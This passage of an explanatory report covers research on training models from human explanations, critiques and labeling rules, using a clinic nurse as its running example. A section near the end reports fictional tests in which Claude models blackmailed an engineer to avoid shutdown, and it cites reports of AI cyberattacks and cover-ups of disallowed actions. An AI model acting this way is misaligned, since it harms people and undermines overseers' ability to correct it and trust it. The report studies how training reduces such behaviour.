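On both measures, marking the misleading patch was more useful than marking the clothing, but labels alone gave the most accurate classifier. Hagos and colleagues consider the improvement in the model's reasons worth the small loss of accuracy. The patches may have done little harm, since the areas relied on by models trained only on labels barely overlapped with them. As in Teso and Kersting's experiment, the marks were perfect and no people took part.

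Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, favor marking the valid parts. They argue that an expert can state the right reason more easily than she can list every wrong reason a model might use, and that if she already knows of a misleading feature, removing it from the data is simpler than marking it. Their argument is convincing when the expert marks cases before training. But once she can see the model's reasons, she can cross out wrong ones she would never have predicted, as the nurse does with "morning".

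### How many examples a marked region can save

Many methods for images add to training a second penalty that grows as the areas the model relies on move away from the areas the expert marked. Tao and Shokri write that this often fails because the tools for finding what a model relies on are unreliable, and because the two penalties can pull the weights in opposite directions.

Their own method alternates between ordinary training on labels and a second step that uses the marked region. In the second step, the software blanks out everything outside that region and runs the remaining picture through the network's early layers, which turn pixels into features. It then adjusts one extra layer so that the features of the full picture come closer to those of the marked region. Only that layer changes in this step, which keeps the two goals from conflicting.

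Tao and Shokri tested this on simple drawings of triangles, on drawings of foxes and cats, and on photographs of two bird species that look alike except for the size of their beaks. A network trained on 50 marked drawings of foxes and cats classified 75.0 percent of new drawings correctly, about the same as one trained on 500 drawings with labels alone (75.4 percent). The difference in the number of drawings needed was proportionally smaller at higher accuracy, where 300 marked drawings gave 84.8 percent and 1,000 labeled ones gave 83.7 percent. Tao and Shokri estimate that marking reduced the number of training examples needed by a factor of three to ten overall. Marking the beaks in 60 bird photographs raised accuracy from 68.4 to 86.0 percent.

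Marked regions also made the results more consistent. When Tao and Shokri trained ten networks on the same 50 fox and cat drawings with labels alone, pairs of networks gave the same answer on an average of 56 percent of new drawings. Adding marked regions raised that average to 93 percent.

In another test, they added a small square to each training drawing, in one corner for foxes and another for cats. Networks trained on labels alone got about 60 percent of drawings without the squares right, whether they had seen 50 examples or 1,000. This is the same problem as "morning" in the clinic example. Networks trained with marked regions got between 70 and 73 percent right, and they did not improve with more examples either.

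These savings are large, but they come from small networks and mostly from drawings made for the experiments. The marked region always contained enough information to determine the label, but an expert's marks may not. On the same pictures, an older method that uses a second penalty rarely did better than training on labels alone, so the benefit depended on the training method as well as the marks.

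### What people leave unmarked

People usually give only some of their reasons. In Zaidan and colleagues' study of four annotators, the least thorough marked about 5 phrases per review and the most thorough about 11. The most thorough annotator marked text that overlapped with 80 percent of the least thorough annotator's phrases, while the least thorough marked text that overlapped with only 40 percent of the most thorough annotator's. An annotator may therefore leave a phrase unmarked because she has already marked enough.

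Zaidan and colleagues' constraint copes well with missing marks because it requires the highlighted words to count and leaves the others unrestricted. Keeping a random share of the highlights in every review gave about the same results as keeping all the highlights in that share of the reviews. By contrast, a penalty for relying on anything outside the marked region treats every unmarked part as irrelevant. If the nurse underlines "chest" but not "short of breath", such a penalty will teach the software to ignore breathlessness.

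Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that people tend to comment on the few features that surprise them most and ignore the rest. Laypeople are also poor at correcting a model's weights numerically, so it is safer to ask the nurse whether a word matters than how much it matters. The software then has to set the size of the change. One system they describe raised a word's weight by 20 percent for the class the word supported and lowered it by 20 percent for the other class. This worked well, but they note that it is unclear why 20 percent should be the right amount. They also warn that corrections that each improve one prediction can make the model worse overall.

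Two people can mark the same words for opposite reasons. One of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators highlighted part of "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as evidence for a favorable review, and another highlighted part of it as evidence for an unfavorable one. The sentence contains both praise and criticism, and a highlight does not show how the annotator weighed them.

*A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) found almost no studies that compared different ways of training on explanations, so there is little evidence on which method suits which kind of mark. The survey also points out that someone who can label a case correctly may be unable to give a valid reason, which takes deeper knowledge.

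Highlights cannot convey knowledge that is missing from the case. Suppose a patient writes "I finished my tablets on Monday", and a nurse marks the message urgent because he takes a drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly. She can highlight "finished my tablets", but the software may then flag everyone who has finished a course of antibiotics. To prevent that, she has to write down what she knows about the drug.

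## Written critiques and reasons

Where a highlight falls short, the nurse can write a sentence, such as "He takes a drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly, so he needs more today." If the software has drafted a reply to the patient, she can also write a critique, a comment on what is wrong with the draft and perhaps how to fix it. Software that only adds up word weights can't use such a sentence, because a remark about drug withdrawal doesn't correspond to particular weights the way a highlighted phrase does. A language model can read the remark and revise its answer, so written feedback is a practical way to train one.

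### How much a critique can narrow the search

In theory, critiques can greatly reduce the number of attempts a learner needs. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) modeled a learner that makes one attempt per round and receives feedback in words. Each attempt also earns a score, which the learner never sees. As in Angluin's work, the learner has a set of hypotheses, but here each one is a text that determines the score and feedback that every attempt would receive. After each round, the learner drops the hypotheses that do not fit the feedback. Those that remain are consistent with the feedback so far, but not proven.

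One of their examples is a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner guesses heads and the coin lands tails. The feedback "miss" rules out nothing, since tails is possible in all three cases. If the feedback adds that the coin seems tail-heavy, the learner can rule out 0.5.

Their measure of difficulty, the transfer eluder dimension, is the length of the longest series of attempts in which, at every attempt, two hypotheses could both fit all the earlier feedback but predict different scores. More exactly, suppose hypothesis B is true. On each earlier attempt, hypothesis A may fit the expected feedback worse than the best-fitting hypothesis does. If these shortfalls add up to at most ε², but A and B differ by more than ε on the score of the new attempt, the new attempt is independent of the earlier ones. The dimension is the length of the longest series in which each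 attempt is independent of those before it, for some tolerance no smaller than the chosen ε.

Xu and colleagues worked this out for a problem whose hidden solution has *L* steps, with *S* options at each. An attempt scores 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table is a direct count for a learner that never repeats a mistake.

| Feedback on a wrong attempt | Order of difficulty | 10 options, 5 steps | Most wrong attempts possible |
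|---|---|---|---|
| It is wrong | *S*ᴸ | 100,000 | 99,999 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | *S* × *L* | 50 | 45 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | *L* | 5 | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 | 1 |

The formulas describe how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so the 50 does not mean that the learner must ask fifty questions. A sixth step would multiply the difficulty of learning from verdicts by ten, but it would add only ten to the difficulty when the expert names the first wrong step, and only one when she also corrects it.

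With verdicts alone, each failure rules out one of 100,000 possible solutions. If the expert names the first wrong step, the learner can keep the earlier steps, which must be right, and try another option at that one, so it makes at most nine wrong attempts per step. If all solutions are equally likely, a verdict on the first attempt carries about 0.0002 bits of information, because the attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. The position of the first mistake carries about 0.5 bits, nearly 3,000 times as much.

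Xu and colleagues also proved that, by their measure, learning from written feedback is never harder than learning from scores, as long as the feedback lets the learner tell apart any two hypotheses that predict different scores.

### When the learner misreads the critique

These results rest on the assumptions that the learner's set of hypotheses includes the true one, that the learner can work out from any hypothesis how well each attempt would score, and that it can tell whether a hypothesis fits a given piece of feedback. The feedback must also be right on average, so that no false hypothesis fits it better in the long run than the true one.

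A critique is easier to misread than a verdict of "wrong". Suppose the expert numbers the five steps from one, while the learner numbers them from zero. The expert writes that the first mistake is in step 3. The learner takes this to mean its fourth step, so it assumes the third is correct and tries another option for the fourth. The third step is still wrong, so the expert gives the same critique again. After ten attempts, the learner has ruled out every option for the fourth step, which may have been right from the start, and has never reconsidered the third.

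The misunderstanding can be harder to notice when feedback is in ordinary language. If the nurse calls a draft reply "too vague about when to come in", she may want it to say that the patient must come today, while the model adds the clinic's opening hours. Xu and colleagues show that their guarantees can hold despite small errors in how the learner reads feedback, and random misreadings tend to average out. But a consistent misreading can make a false hypothesis fit better than the true one, so that the learner rejects the true one.

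The transfer eluder dimension can also be infinite for an easy problem. Suppose the feedback names the best action but reveals nothing about the other actions' scores. The learner can succeed from the second round on, yet the dimension is infinite because those scores remain unknown. The dimension can therefore guarantee how fast a learner can succeed, but it doesn't prove that every learner must take that long. It also can't be computed directly for a language model.

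Xu and colleagues tested the idea by having a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, play Battleship and Minesweeper with written feedback. The model wrote several hypotheses about the hidden board, proposed the best move under each and scored every move under every hypothesis. If one move was best under all of them, the program played it. Otherwise, it played the move with the highest score under any hypothesis. This method earned more reward than having the model reason once and move, and the advantage was large in Minesweeper, where gathering information matters most. The feedback came from the games, so the test did not show how well the model would cope with a person's comments.

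### An answer or a standard

In Xu and colleagues' table, the full solution ranks above every other kind of feedback. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) seemingly reached the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They proved that unlimited comparisons narrow down a teacher's standard more than unlimited demonstrations do.

In their model, the score of any course of action is a weighted sum of its features, and the learner has to find the weights *w*. Every piece of feedback shows that the teacher prefers one course of action to another, which gives an inequality:

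*w*·(Φ⁺ − Φ⁻) ≥ 0

Here Φ⁺ and Φ⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected courses. Each inequality rules out some weights, and the best feedback rules out the most.

Suppose the nurse's standard for replies to patients has one weight for accuracy and one for politeness, and each reply either has a quality or lacks it. If she writes a model reply that is accurate and polite, the software can infer that neither weight is negative, because she would have left out a quality with a negative weight. This leaves a quarter of the possible combinations of weights, whereas one comparison leaves half. Her next model reply will also be accurate and polite, so it adds nothing. But a comparison between an accurate but curt reply and a polite but wrong one shows which quality she values more, and a full set of comparisons leaves only an eighth of the combinations.

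Larian and colleagues found the same reversal in a small grid world, where an agent must cross two kinds of cell to reach a goal. With five random pieces of feedback of the same kind, demonstrations left the fewest weights consistent with the feedback, because each one implies that the demonstrated route beats many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the fewest, because they can rank any two routes, including two bad ones. Both findings assume that the teacher makes no mistakes and that the standard is a weighted sum of known features.

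The apparent conflict with Xu and colleagues comes from a difference in goals. Their learner has to find the answer to one problem, so a full solution from the teacher is all it needs. Larian and colleagues' learner has to learn the standard behind many answers so that it can act well in new situations, and one perfect answer may reveal little about the trade-offs in that standard. The nurse's model reply is the best guidance for answering this patient, but to choose between imperfect replies to other patients, the software also needs information about what she would give up first.

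Even unlimited feedback may not fully determine the standard if it all comes from one setting. Larian and colleagues proved that some doubt about the standard remains whenever another setting allows differences between courses of action that the first does not. For example, if every candidate reply at the clinic is polite, no feedback on those replies can show how much politeness matters. In their experiments, choosing varied settings and informative feedback within them brought the loss on new grids to zero or nearly zero for every kind of feedback, while feedback from randomly chosen settings did worse.

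A written reason could replace many comparisons, since "accuracy matters more than politeness" states the trade-off directly. Larian and colleagues did not include written reasons, and their method would need someone to translate the sentence into an inequality. A language model can use the sentence as written, but it may not draw the right inference.

### Turning critiques into better first attempts

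A language model can use a critique without any training. The clinic can put the draft and the nurse's comment into the model's prompt and ask for a revision. But the benefit ends with that conversation, and the next draft may have the same fault. For the critique to have a lasting effect, training has to change the model's weights so that its first drafts improve even without a comment.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this. All but one use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. The main baseline was GRPO, a common version of reinforcement learning for language models. It samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

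Adding critiques to this process was often not enough. In one baseline, the model attempted a question, read a critique, tried again and received a score for both attempts. It learned to use the critiques, and its second attempts improved. But on most tasks its first attempts, made before it read a critique, were no better or only slightly better than after training on scores alone.

Song and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, self-distillation, uses the revision as a lesson for the first attempt. The model answers a question, receives a critique and writes a revision. Training then changes the probability that the model would write this revision when it sees only the original question. The direction and size of the change depend on

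*A* = *R*(revision) − average *R*(first attempts)

where *R* is the score, from 0 to 1. If two of eight first attempts at a puzzle are right, the average is 0.25. A correct revision then has an *A* of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while a wrong revision has an *A* of −0.25 and becomes less likely.

Comparing each revision with the average revision fails when the critiques are good. If all eight revisions are right, each one's score equals the average, *A* is zero and the model learns nothing, even if most of its first attempts were wrong. If revisions succeed 95 percent of the time, this would happen in about two-thirds of groups of eight. In the experiments, comparing revisions with the average first attempt worked better. It also beat the simpler method of copying only the correct revisions, which ignores what the model could learn from the wrong ones.

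The second remedy, feedback modeling, trains the model to predict the critique. The model sees the question and its own attempt, and training raises the probability of each word the critic wrote. This runs alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. It helps most early in training, when the model hardly ever succeeds. If one attempt in a thousand is right, Song and colleagues' analysis implies that the model may need on the order of a thousand attempts to estimate reliably how a single aspect of its weights should change, whereas a critique gives it something to learn from after every failure.

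The two remedies use an expert's critique differently. Suppose the nurse criticizes a draft because the patient must not stop taking his drug suddenly, and the model revises the draft to tell him to collect more today. Self-distillation trains the model to give the revised advice in response to messages like his, so her reason affects the weights only through the revision. Feedback modeling trains the model on her reason directly.

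Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on logic and path-finding puzzles, mathematics and story writing. The table shows its scores on first attempts, without any critique. Scores for puzzles and mathematics are the percentage correct, and writing is scored from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | Scores only | Scores, with critiques to read | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
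|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

(The mathematics results are for a model trained on a set of problems called DeepMath.)

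Both remedies more than doubled the accuracy achieved with scores alone on Knights and Knaves, where the solver must work out who is lying, and on Shortest Path. On Binary Matrix, just letting the model read critiques during training produced most of the gain. Results in mathematics improved much less. Song and colleagues suggest that critiques help most when the test resembles the training, as it did for the puzzles and for LitBench's stories. But some of the benefit carried over to other kinds of writing, since the model tested on WritingBench was trained only on stories.

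They also tested Feedback Descent, which uses comments to improve a text without changing the model's weights. It scored 8.25 on LitBench, close to the two new methods, but on the puzzles any gain over the untrained model was within chance variation. A model trained to predict critiques can also critique its own answers when in use. On Knights and Knaves and MATH500, repeated self-criticism improved the answers, but the gains leveled off after a few rounds.

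### Whether the content of the critique matters

Some of these gains could come from the second attempt rather than the critique. Song and colleagues checked this by replacing each critique with a single sentence stating whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500, so the model had benefited from the critiques' account of what was wrong.

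Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, studied questions that a model still failed after ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped improving it. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, did not improve further even with eight times as many training questions, and it failed all four attempts on 29 percent of them. They had it retry those questions with one of three kinds of comment. It solved about 7 percent when told only that its solution was incorrect, and about the same when also given the correct final answer. With a step-by-step critique, it solved 55 percent, even though only about 60 percent of the critiques were valid.

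In Xu and colleagues' table, the most helpful feedback is the full solution with all its steps. The final answer, which failed as feedback, omits those steps, so a learner that knows the answer should be 7/25 still has to find where its reasoning went wrong.

Their training method, Critique-GRPO, has the model revise its answers only when every answer in a group is wrong. It then adds a few of the revisions to the group, with priority to correct ones, and gives extra weight to successful steps that the model was unlikely to take on its own. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

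| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Scores only, better of two versions | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Revision after "incorrect" | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Revision after "incorrect" and the right final answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Revision after a step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

For both models, a little over half of the improvement over training on scores alone appeared only with the step-by-step critique. The rest came with revisions that followed a verdict with no explanation. This split is approximate, because the model that wrote the step-by-step critiques also decided which answers to reward, while the other runs checked answers against the correct ones. The improvement also depended heavily on how training used the revisions. Without the extra weight on unfamiliar steps, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.0 percent, only 1.3 points above training on scores alone.

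### Critics that were not human experts

AI models, not human experts, wrote the critiques in both sets of experiments. Song and colleagues used Qwen3-235B, which has about thirty times as many parameters as the learner. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and also tried other critics, including the learner itself.

The choice of critic made little difference. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1 percent on Zhang and colleagues' tests with its own critiques, compared with 68.3 percent in the main experiment. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to criticize mathematics was slightly more useful to Qwen2.5-7B than GPT-4o was. So a critique can help a learner that already has most of the knowledge it needs, by getting it to check its work or try a different approach. But the main reason to consult an expert is that she knows something the learner does not, and these experiments provide little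 evidence about that case. The nurse's remark about the drug might help more than any of these critiques, or an unfamiliar fact might be harder for the model to learn from than a hint about its arithmetic.

Human critiques would probably also differ in form. A model critic can comment on every failed attempt in the same format and length. People leave out reasons that seem obvious, as the film reviewers' highlights showed, and they may criticize the tone of one draft and the medical advice in the next. Song and colleagues warn that real feedback may be noisy or subjective and will probably need filtering.

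Both methods also require new critiques throughout training, because the model's mistakes change as it learns. If a critique takes the nurse five minutes, she can write 24 in her two hours a week. She could instead critique a small sample and have a model imitate her comments on the rest, but then the quality of the training would depend on how well the model imitates her. Some projects use experts' written reasons to revise a codebook, and others turn recurring criticisms into a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring answers. Neither approach requires the expert to comment on every attempt.

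The clinic would also have difficulty checking the revisions. A program could verify the answers to the puzzles and mathematics problems, and a language model graded the stories. Training can use such scores to discard or penalize a revision that follows from a bad or misunderstood critique. The clinic has no automatic test of whether a revised reply is safe, so the nurse would have to read the revision too. Otherwise, the model might learn from its own misreading of her comment.

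### Training on reasons instead of good examples

Reasons can also accompany good behavior, to show a model why it was right. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried this after some of them took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests. In one test, a model working as an office assistant learned that an engineer was about to shut it down, and it had the means to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, which acted harmfully an average of 22 percent of the time across three such tests.

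The researchers first used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled the tests, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate to 15 percent. They then generated the assistant's responses with an added instruction, such as to be open about its uncertainty and respect human decisions, and removed the instruction before training. In the resulting transcripts, the assistant was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation as well as take the right action. Training on these lowered the rate to 3 percent.

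The most efficient data was quite unlike the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, so the assistant had no chance to do anything harmful itself.

| Training data | Amount (tokens, or word pieces) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good actions | about 30 million | 15% |
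| Scenarios like the tests, good actions and more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data thus matched a dataset 28 times its size. It also did best overall on a broader set of automated checks for misbehavior, where training on scenarios like the tests had reduced misbehavior less. One plausible explanation is the same credit-assignment problem that labels have. A transcript in which an assistant declines to blackmail an engineer fits many lessons, from "don't blackmail engineers" to "don't harm people to protect yourself", and a stated reason favors some of these lessons over others. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning, but they acknowledge that they can't fully explain several of their results.

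The comparison does not isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the added instructions changed both which values the responses expressed and how much the assistant explained. The effect of the advice data also depended heavily on a last step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training. The unrewritten responses also gave advice about ethical dilemmas, so it seems that giving reasons was not enough and the reasons had to be good.

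Success on a few unfamiliar tests does not show that such training works everywhere. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited number of situations and that most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Claude and other AI systems had shown notable unwanted behavior, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey argued that researchers increasingly need to examine models' internal workings, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

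They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well, with narration that gives its reasons. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related work, Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* reports that teaching a model the content of its specification, a document describing how it should behave, improves how it generalizes from later alignment training.

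As with the critiques, a model wrote most of this material. Claude generated and revised the dilemmas, then drafted and rewrote the advice. People designed the process and chose the instructions, but no ethicist explained the right course of action for individual dilemmas. Human guidance shaped the individual conversations mainly through the constitution, which Kutasov and colleagues split into sections so that Claude could refer to the relevant one when rewriting each response.

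## Rule clarifications: approving, stating and settling rules

Like other written standards, a rule from the nurse can guide the clinic's software in giving answers that she never reads. The software can prompt her for a rule in three ways. It can propose one for her to approve ("Are messages that mention the chest and 'this morning' urgent?"). It can prompt her to write one ("Which messages are urgent?"). Or it can prompt her to settle how an existing rule applies ("The instructions are to flag chest pain. Does pain that has lasted a month count?"). To approve a rule, she only has to judge whether it is right. To write one, she has to put her own practice into words and foresee the messages the rule will apply to. To settle one, she may have to make a decision that the clinic has never made.

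Whichever way the software asks, the answer can reach the learner by three routes.

| Route | What happens to the rule | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels | A program applies the rule to unlabeled cases, and a model trains on the resulting labels | The model's weights |
| Written instructions | A language model reads the rule together with each case | The model's answers, for as long as the rule is in its prompt |
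| Rubric criteria | A judge, usually another language model, checks answers against the rule, and the scores become rewards | The model's weights |

### From one rule to thousands of labels

Weak supervision trains a model on labels that rules generate. A labeling rule gives the same label to every case it matches and no label to the rest. For example, a rule might label every comment that contains "http" as spam. Such rules mislabel some cases and contradict one another, so a program called the teacher combines their labels into one label per case. The simplest teacher takes a majority vote, while others estimate how reliable each rule is.

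The teacher's labels then train the student, which is the model that people will actually use. The student's training minimizes

average of −log *p*(expert's label) + λ × average of −log *p*(teacher's label)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the label, and λ sets how much the teacher's labels count. The student can learn more than the rules contain. If messages that match a rule about chest pain often mention breathlessness too, the student may come to recognize an urgent message that mentions only breathlessness.

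Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024) point out in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* that experts find it hard to write enough good rules in one sitting. Their system, INTERVAL, therefore finds candidate rules and has the expert accept or reject them. It first trains a teacher model and a student model on the labels and rules it has. It then picks a case from a group of similar cases for which the student's predictions are uncertain, and requests a label from the expert. It searches for rules that match this case and assign the label the expert gave, keeping those that match at least 100 unlabeled cases and are right on at least 75 percent of the labeled cases they match. Finally, it shows the expert the most precise of these rules, adds it if the expert accepts it, and starts again.

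A rule can combine up to three conditions. Some conditions check for words or phrases in the text, and others check its grammar or whether it contains names or numbers. The most unusual conditions use a small language model to fill in a blank. Given the review "I have been to this restaurant 3 times. I won't go back", INTERVAL adds "Overall, the experience is" and a blank, which the model fills with "terrible". A rule that labels a review negative when the model fills the blank with "terrible" can match reviews that have no words in common.

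One example uses a news story about India's prime minister, labeled "World". The expert accepts a rule that stories containing "prime minister" are world news, and another that stories about politics are world news. A third rule, based on the word "international", fails because business stories also use the word.

An expert who accepts a rule in INTERVAL commits to less than one who gives a rule clarification. The rule only has to be right on most of the cases it matches, because the teacher weighs it against other rules. An expert who accepts the "prime minister" rule can still label one story about a prime minister as business news without withdrawing the rule. If the nurse approved a chest-pain rule in this way, the clinic should treat it as evidence for training, not as an instruction to follow in every case.

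### What ten queries achieved

Karamanolakis and colleagues tested INTERVAL on six tasks: detecting spam in YouTube comments and in text messages, judging whether film reviews and Yelp reviews were favorable, and sorting questions by type and news stories by topic. They measured success by F1, which combines precision (the share of cases given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of cases deserving a label that receive it):

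F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the six tasks.

| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 20 labels per class | 68.0 |
| The same, plus 100 labels chosen by active learning | 76.1 |
| The same 20 per class, plus rules that experts had written | 76.8 |
| The same 20 per class, plus 50 labels and 50 answers about rules (INTERVAL) | 82.8 |
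| All the labels in the training data | 88.0 |

In the abstract, INTERVAL's advantage over the best method using expert-written rules is 7 percent. On these averages it is 6 points, or just under 8 percent. INTERVAL effectively matched active learning with a tenth as many queries, scoring 76.2 with 10 queries against 76.1 for active learning with 100 labels. It kept its advantage as queries increased, scoring 81.1 with 50 queries, while active learning scored 79.9 with 250 labels. On Yelp reviews, INTERVAL would still have matched active learning if answering a question about a rule had taken nine times as much effort as giving a label.

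However, no expert took part. The labels came from the datasets, and a program accepted a rule if it was right on more than a set share of the unlabeled cases it matched, judged by their hidden true labels. For the news stories, the program had 95,920 hidden labels, whereas a person would see one story and one rule and have to estimate from experience how often the rule holds. Karamanolakis and colleagues write that a definitive test with real experts would have been too expensive. The result therefore shows how much ten nearly perfect answers can help, and ten answers from a nurse would probably help less.

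It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the approvals. In a separate experiment, the same kind of machine-found rules scored 77.5 without expert checking. INTERVAL scored 78.2 when the expert judged only rules, not cases. The two experiments were not designed for comparison, but they suggest that approval added little to rules that were already good. It seems to have helped cruder rules much more. Those based only on words and phrases scored 64.6 unchecked, while an earlier system in which an expert judged such rules scored about 75. INTERVAL's best results came from combining the expert's judgments of rules with labels.

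### Is one rule worth many labels?

The usual argument for asking about rules is that one answer produces many labels. If 500 of the clinic's 50,000 messages mention new chest pain, the nurse can label them all by approving one rule. Labeling them one by one would take her more than four hours. The argument holds only if the rule matches many cases, labels them correctly, and adds something the learner did not already know.

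Some rules match too few cases to be worth discussing. If a rule about a rare drug matches five messages, the nurse can label all five in two and a half minutes, without the risk that the rule mislabels another message.

Accuracy matters even more, because a rule's mistakes are likely to have a common cause. If the chest-pain rule is right on 90 percent of its 500 messages, it mislabels 50. If those 50 are all about strained muscles, the software learns that strained muscles are urgent. A tired nurse's mistakes on 50 assorted messages would partly cancel out.

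Karamanolakis and colleagues measured how much accuracy matters by training students on different subsets of the rules that experts had written for the six tasks. They tried more than 1,000 combinations of rules, teachers and students per task, and looked for the weight *a* that best predicted the student's score from the teacher's precision and coverage:

student's F1 ≈ precisionᵃ × coverage¹⁻ᵃ

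Precision had the larger weight in every task, from 0.54 for news stories to 1.00 for spam in text messages. For YouTube comments, *a* was 0.80, so halving a teacher's precision would lower the student's predicted score by 43 percent, compared with only 13 percent for halving its coverage. This is probably because a student can extend what it learns to cases that no rule matches, but often cannot tell a rule's wrong labels from its right ones. Some YouTube teachers with an F1 of 20 or less trained students that scored 80 or more. The nurse should therefore add "unless it hurts only when pressed" to her rule, even though the rule will match fewer messages.

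The labels may also repeat what the software has already learned. If it already gives most chest-pain messages a 95 percent chance of being urgent, 500 more labels will mostly confirm its predictions. INTERVAL had a similar problem with extra rules. Allowing up to two rule queries per case raised its average F1 slightly, from 82.8 to 83.0, but allowing up to five lowered it to 82.1. The extra rules were less accurate or redundant, and labels would have been a better use of the queries.

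Because these conditions vary, a rule does not replace a fixed number of labels. For film reviews, five expert-written rules did better than 100 extra labels (an F1 of 71.2 against 67.6). But for question types, 68 expert-written rules did worse than 100 extra labels (57.0 against 61.4).

The third condition has become harder to meet now that the learner is often a language model trained on a lot of medical text. Such a model has probably learned that new chest pain can be an emergency, but it can't infer from that text whether this clinic wants month-old chest pain in the urgent queue, because the clinic decides that. Answers that settle such decisions are therefore more likely to give the model new information than general medical rules are.

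### Rules that a model reads

A language model can follow a rule directly, without a teacher, a student or further training. But a short rule leaves many cases open, and each model decides those cases based on its own training. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tried to settle such cases with very long codebooks. They work at Cisco AI Defense, which uses their definitions in its content-moderation platform.

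They tested codebooks for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. The harassment codebook is more than 300 lines long. Harassment must involve a real target, hostile personal intent, and behavior such as threats or sustained abuse, and the codebook includes rulings on many borderline cases. For instance, a request to write a bomb threat does not count as harassment if the threat has no identifiable target.

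Berlin and Swanda find the gaps in the codebook by having models from different companies label the same conversations. Where the models disagree, a model traces the disagreement to a passage and drafts an amendment, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. Each accepted amendment settles the rule for every later conversation of that kind, but, as in INTERVAL, the person only has to judge a proposal.

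They then compared the codebooks with one-paragraph definitions on real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The codebooks' largest reduction in disagreement between two models was 57-fold, on whether the user intended harassment. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 disagreed on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with the short definition and on 0.4 with the codebook. On whether a conversation contained hate speech, disagreement between Google's Gemini 3.1 and Opus 4.6 fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

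Some of this agreement may arise because the models flag fewer conversations. Fewer than one in a hundred conversations involved harassment, and two models that never flagged anything would agree perfectly. Under the harassment codebook, models should flag a conversation only if every required element is clearly present. Berlin and Swanda credit the improvement to the codebooks' explicit exclusions, such as fiction with no real target.

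Long codebooks also need capable models to apply them. GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller model, disagreed with Opus 4.6 much more often, and in 93 percent of those disagreements it had flagged a conversation that Opus 4.6 had not. It flagged conversations for harmful words without applying the exclusions. Even the strongest models still had 191 disagreements. In most of those that Berlin and Swanda examined, each model cited a different provision of the same codebook. Adding rules therefore means the expert also has to decide what to do when two of them conflict.

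### Agreement and correctness

Berlin and Swanda also claim that models follow the codebooks more faithfully than people do. They had human annotators and three models use the same codebooks to label 392 prompts from HarmBench, a public safety test. The table shows the number of prompts per 1,000 on which three raters did not all agree about the user's intent.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
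|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

In 91 cases where most people and most models gave different answers, annotators often picked one category when several applied. They also reacted to alarming language without checking all the required elements. One rule may explain much of the large gap for non-violent crime. The codebook counts piracy as a crime, but in about 100 cases like "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?", three of the four annotators did not flag the request.

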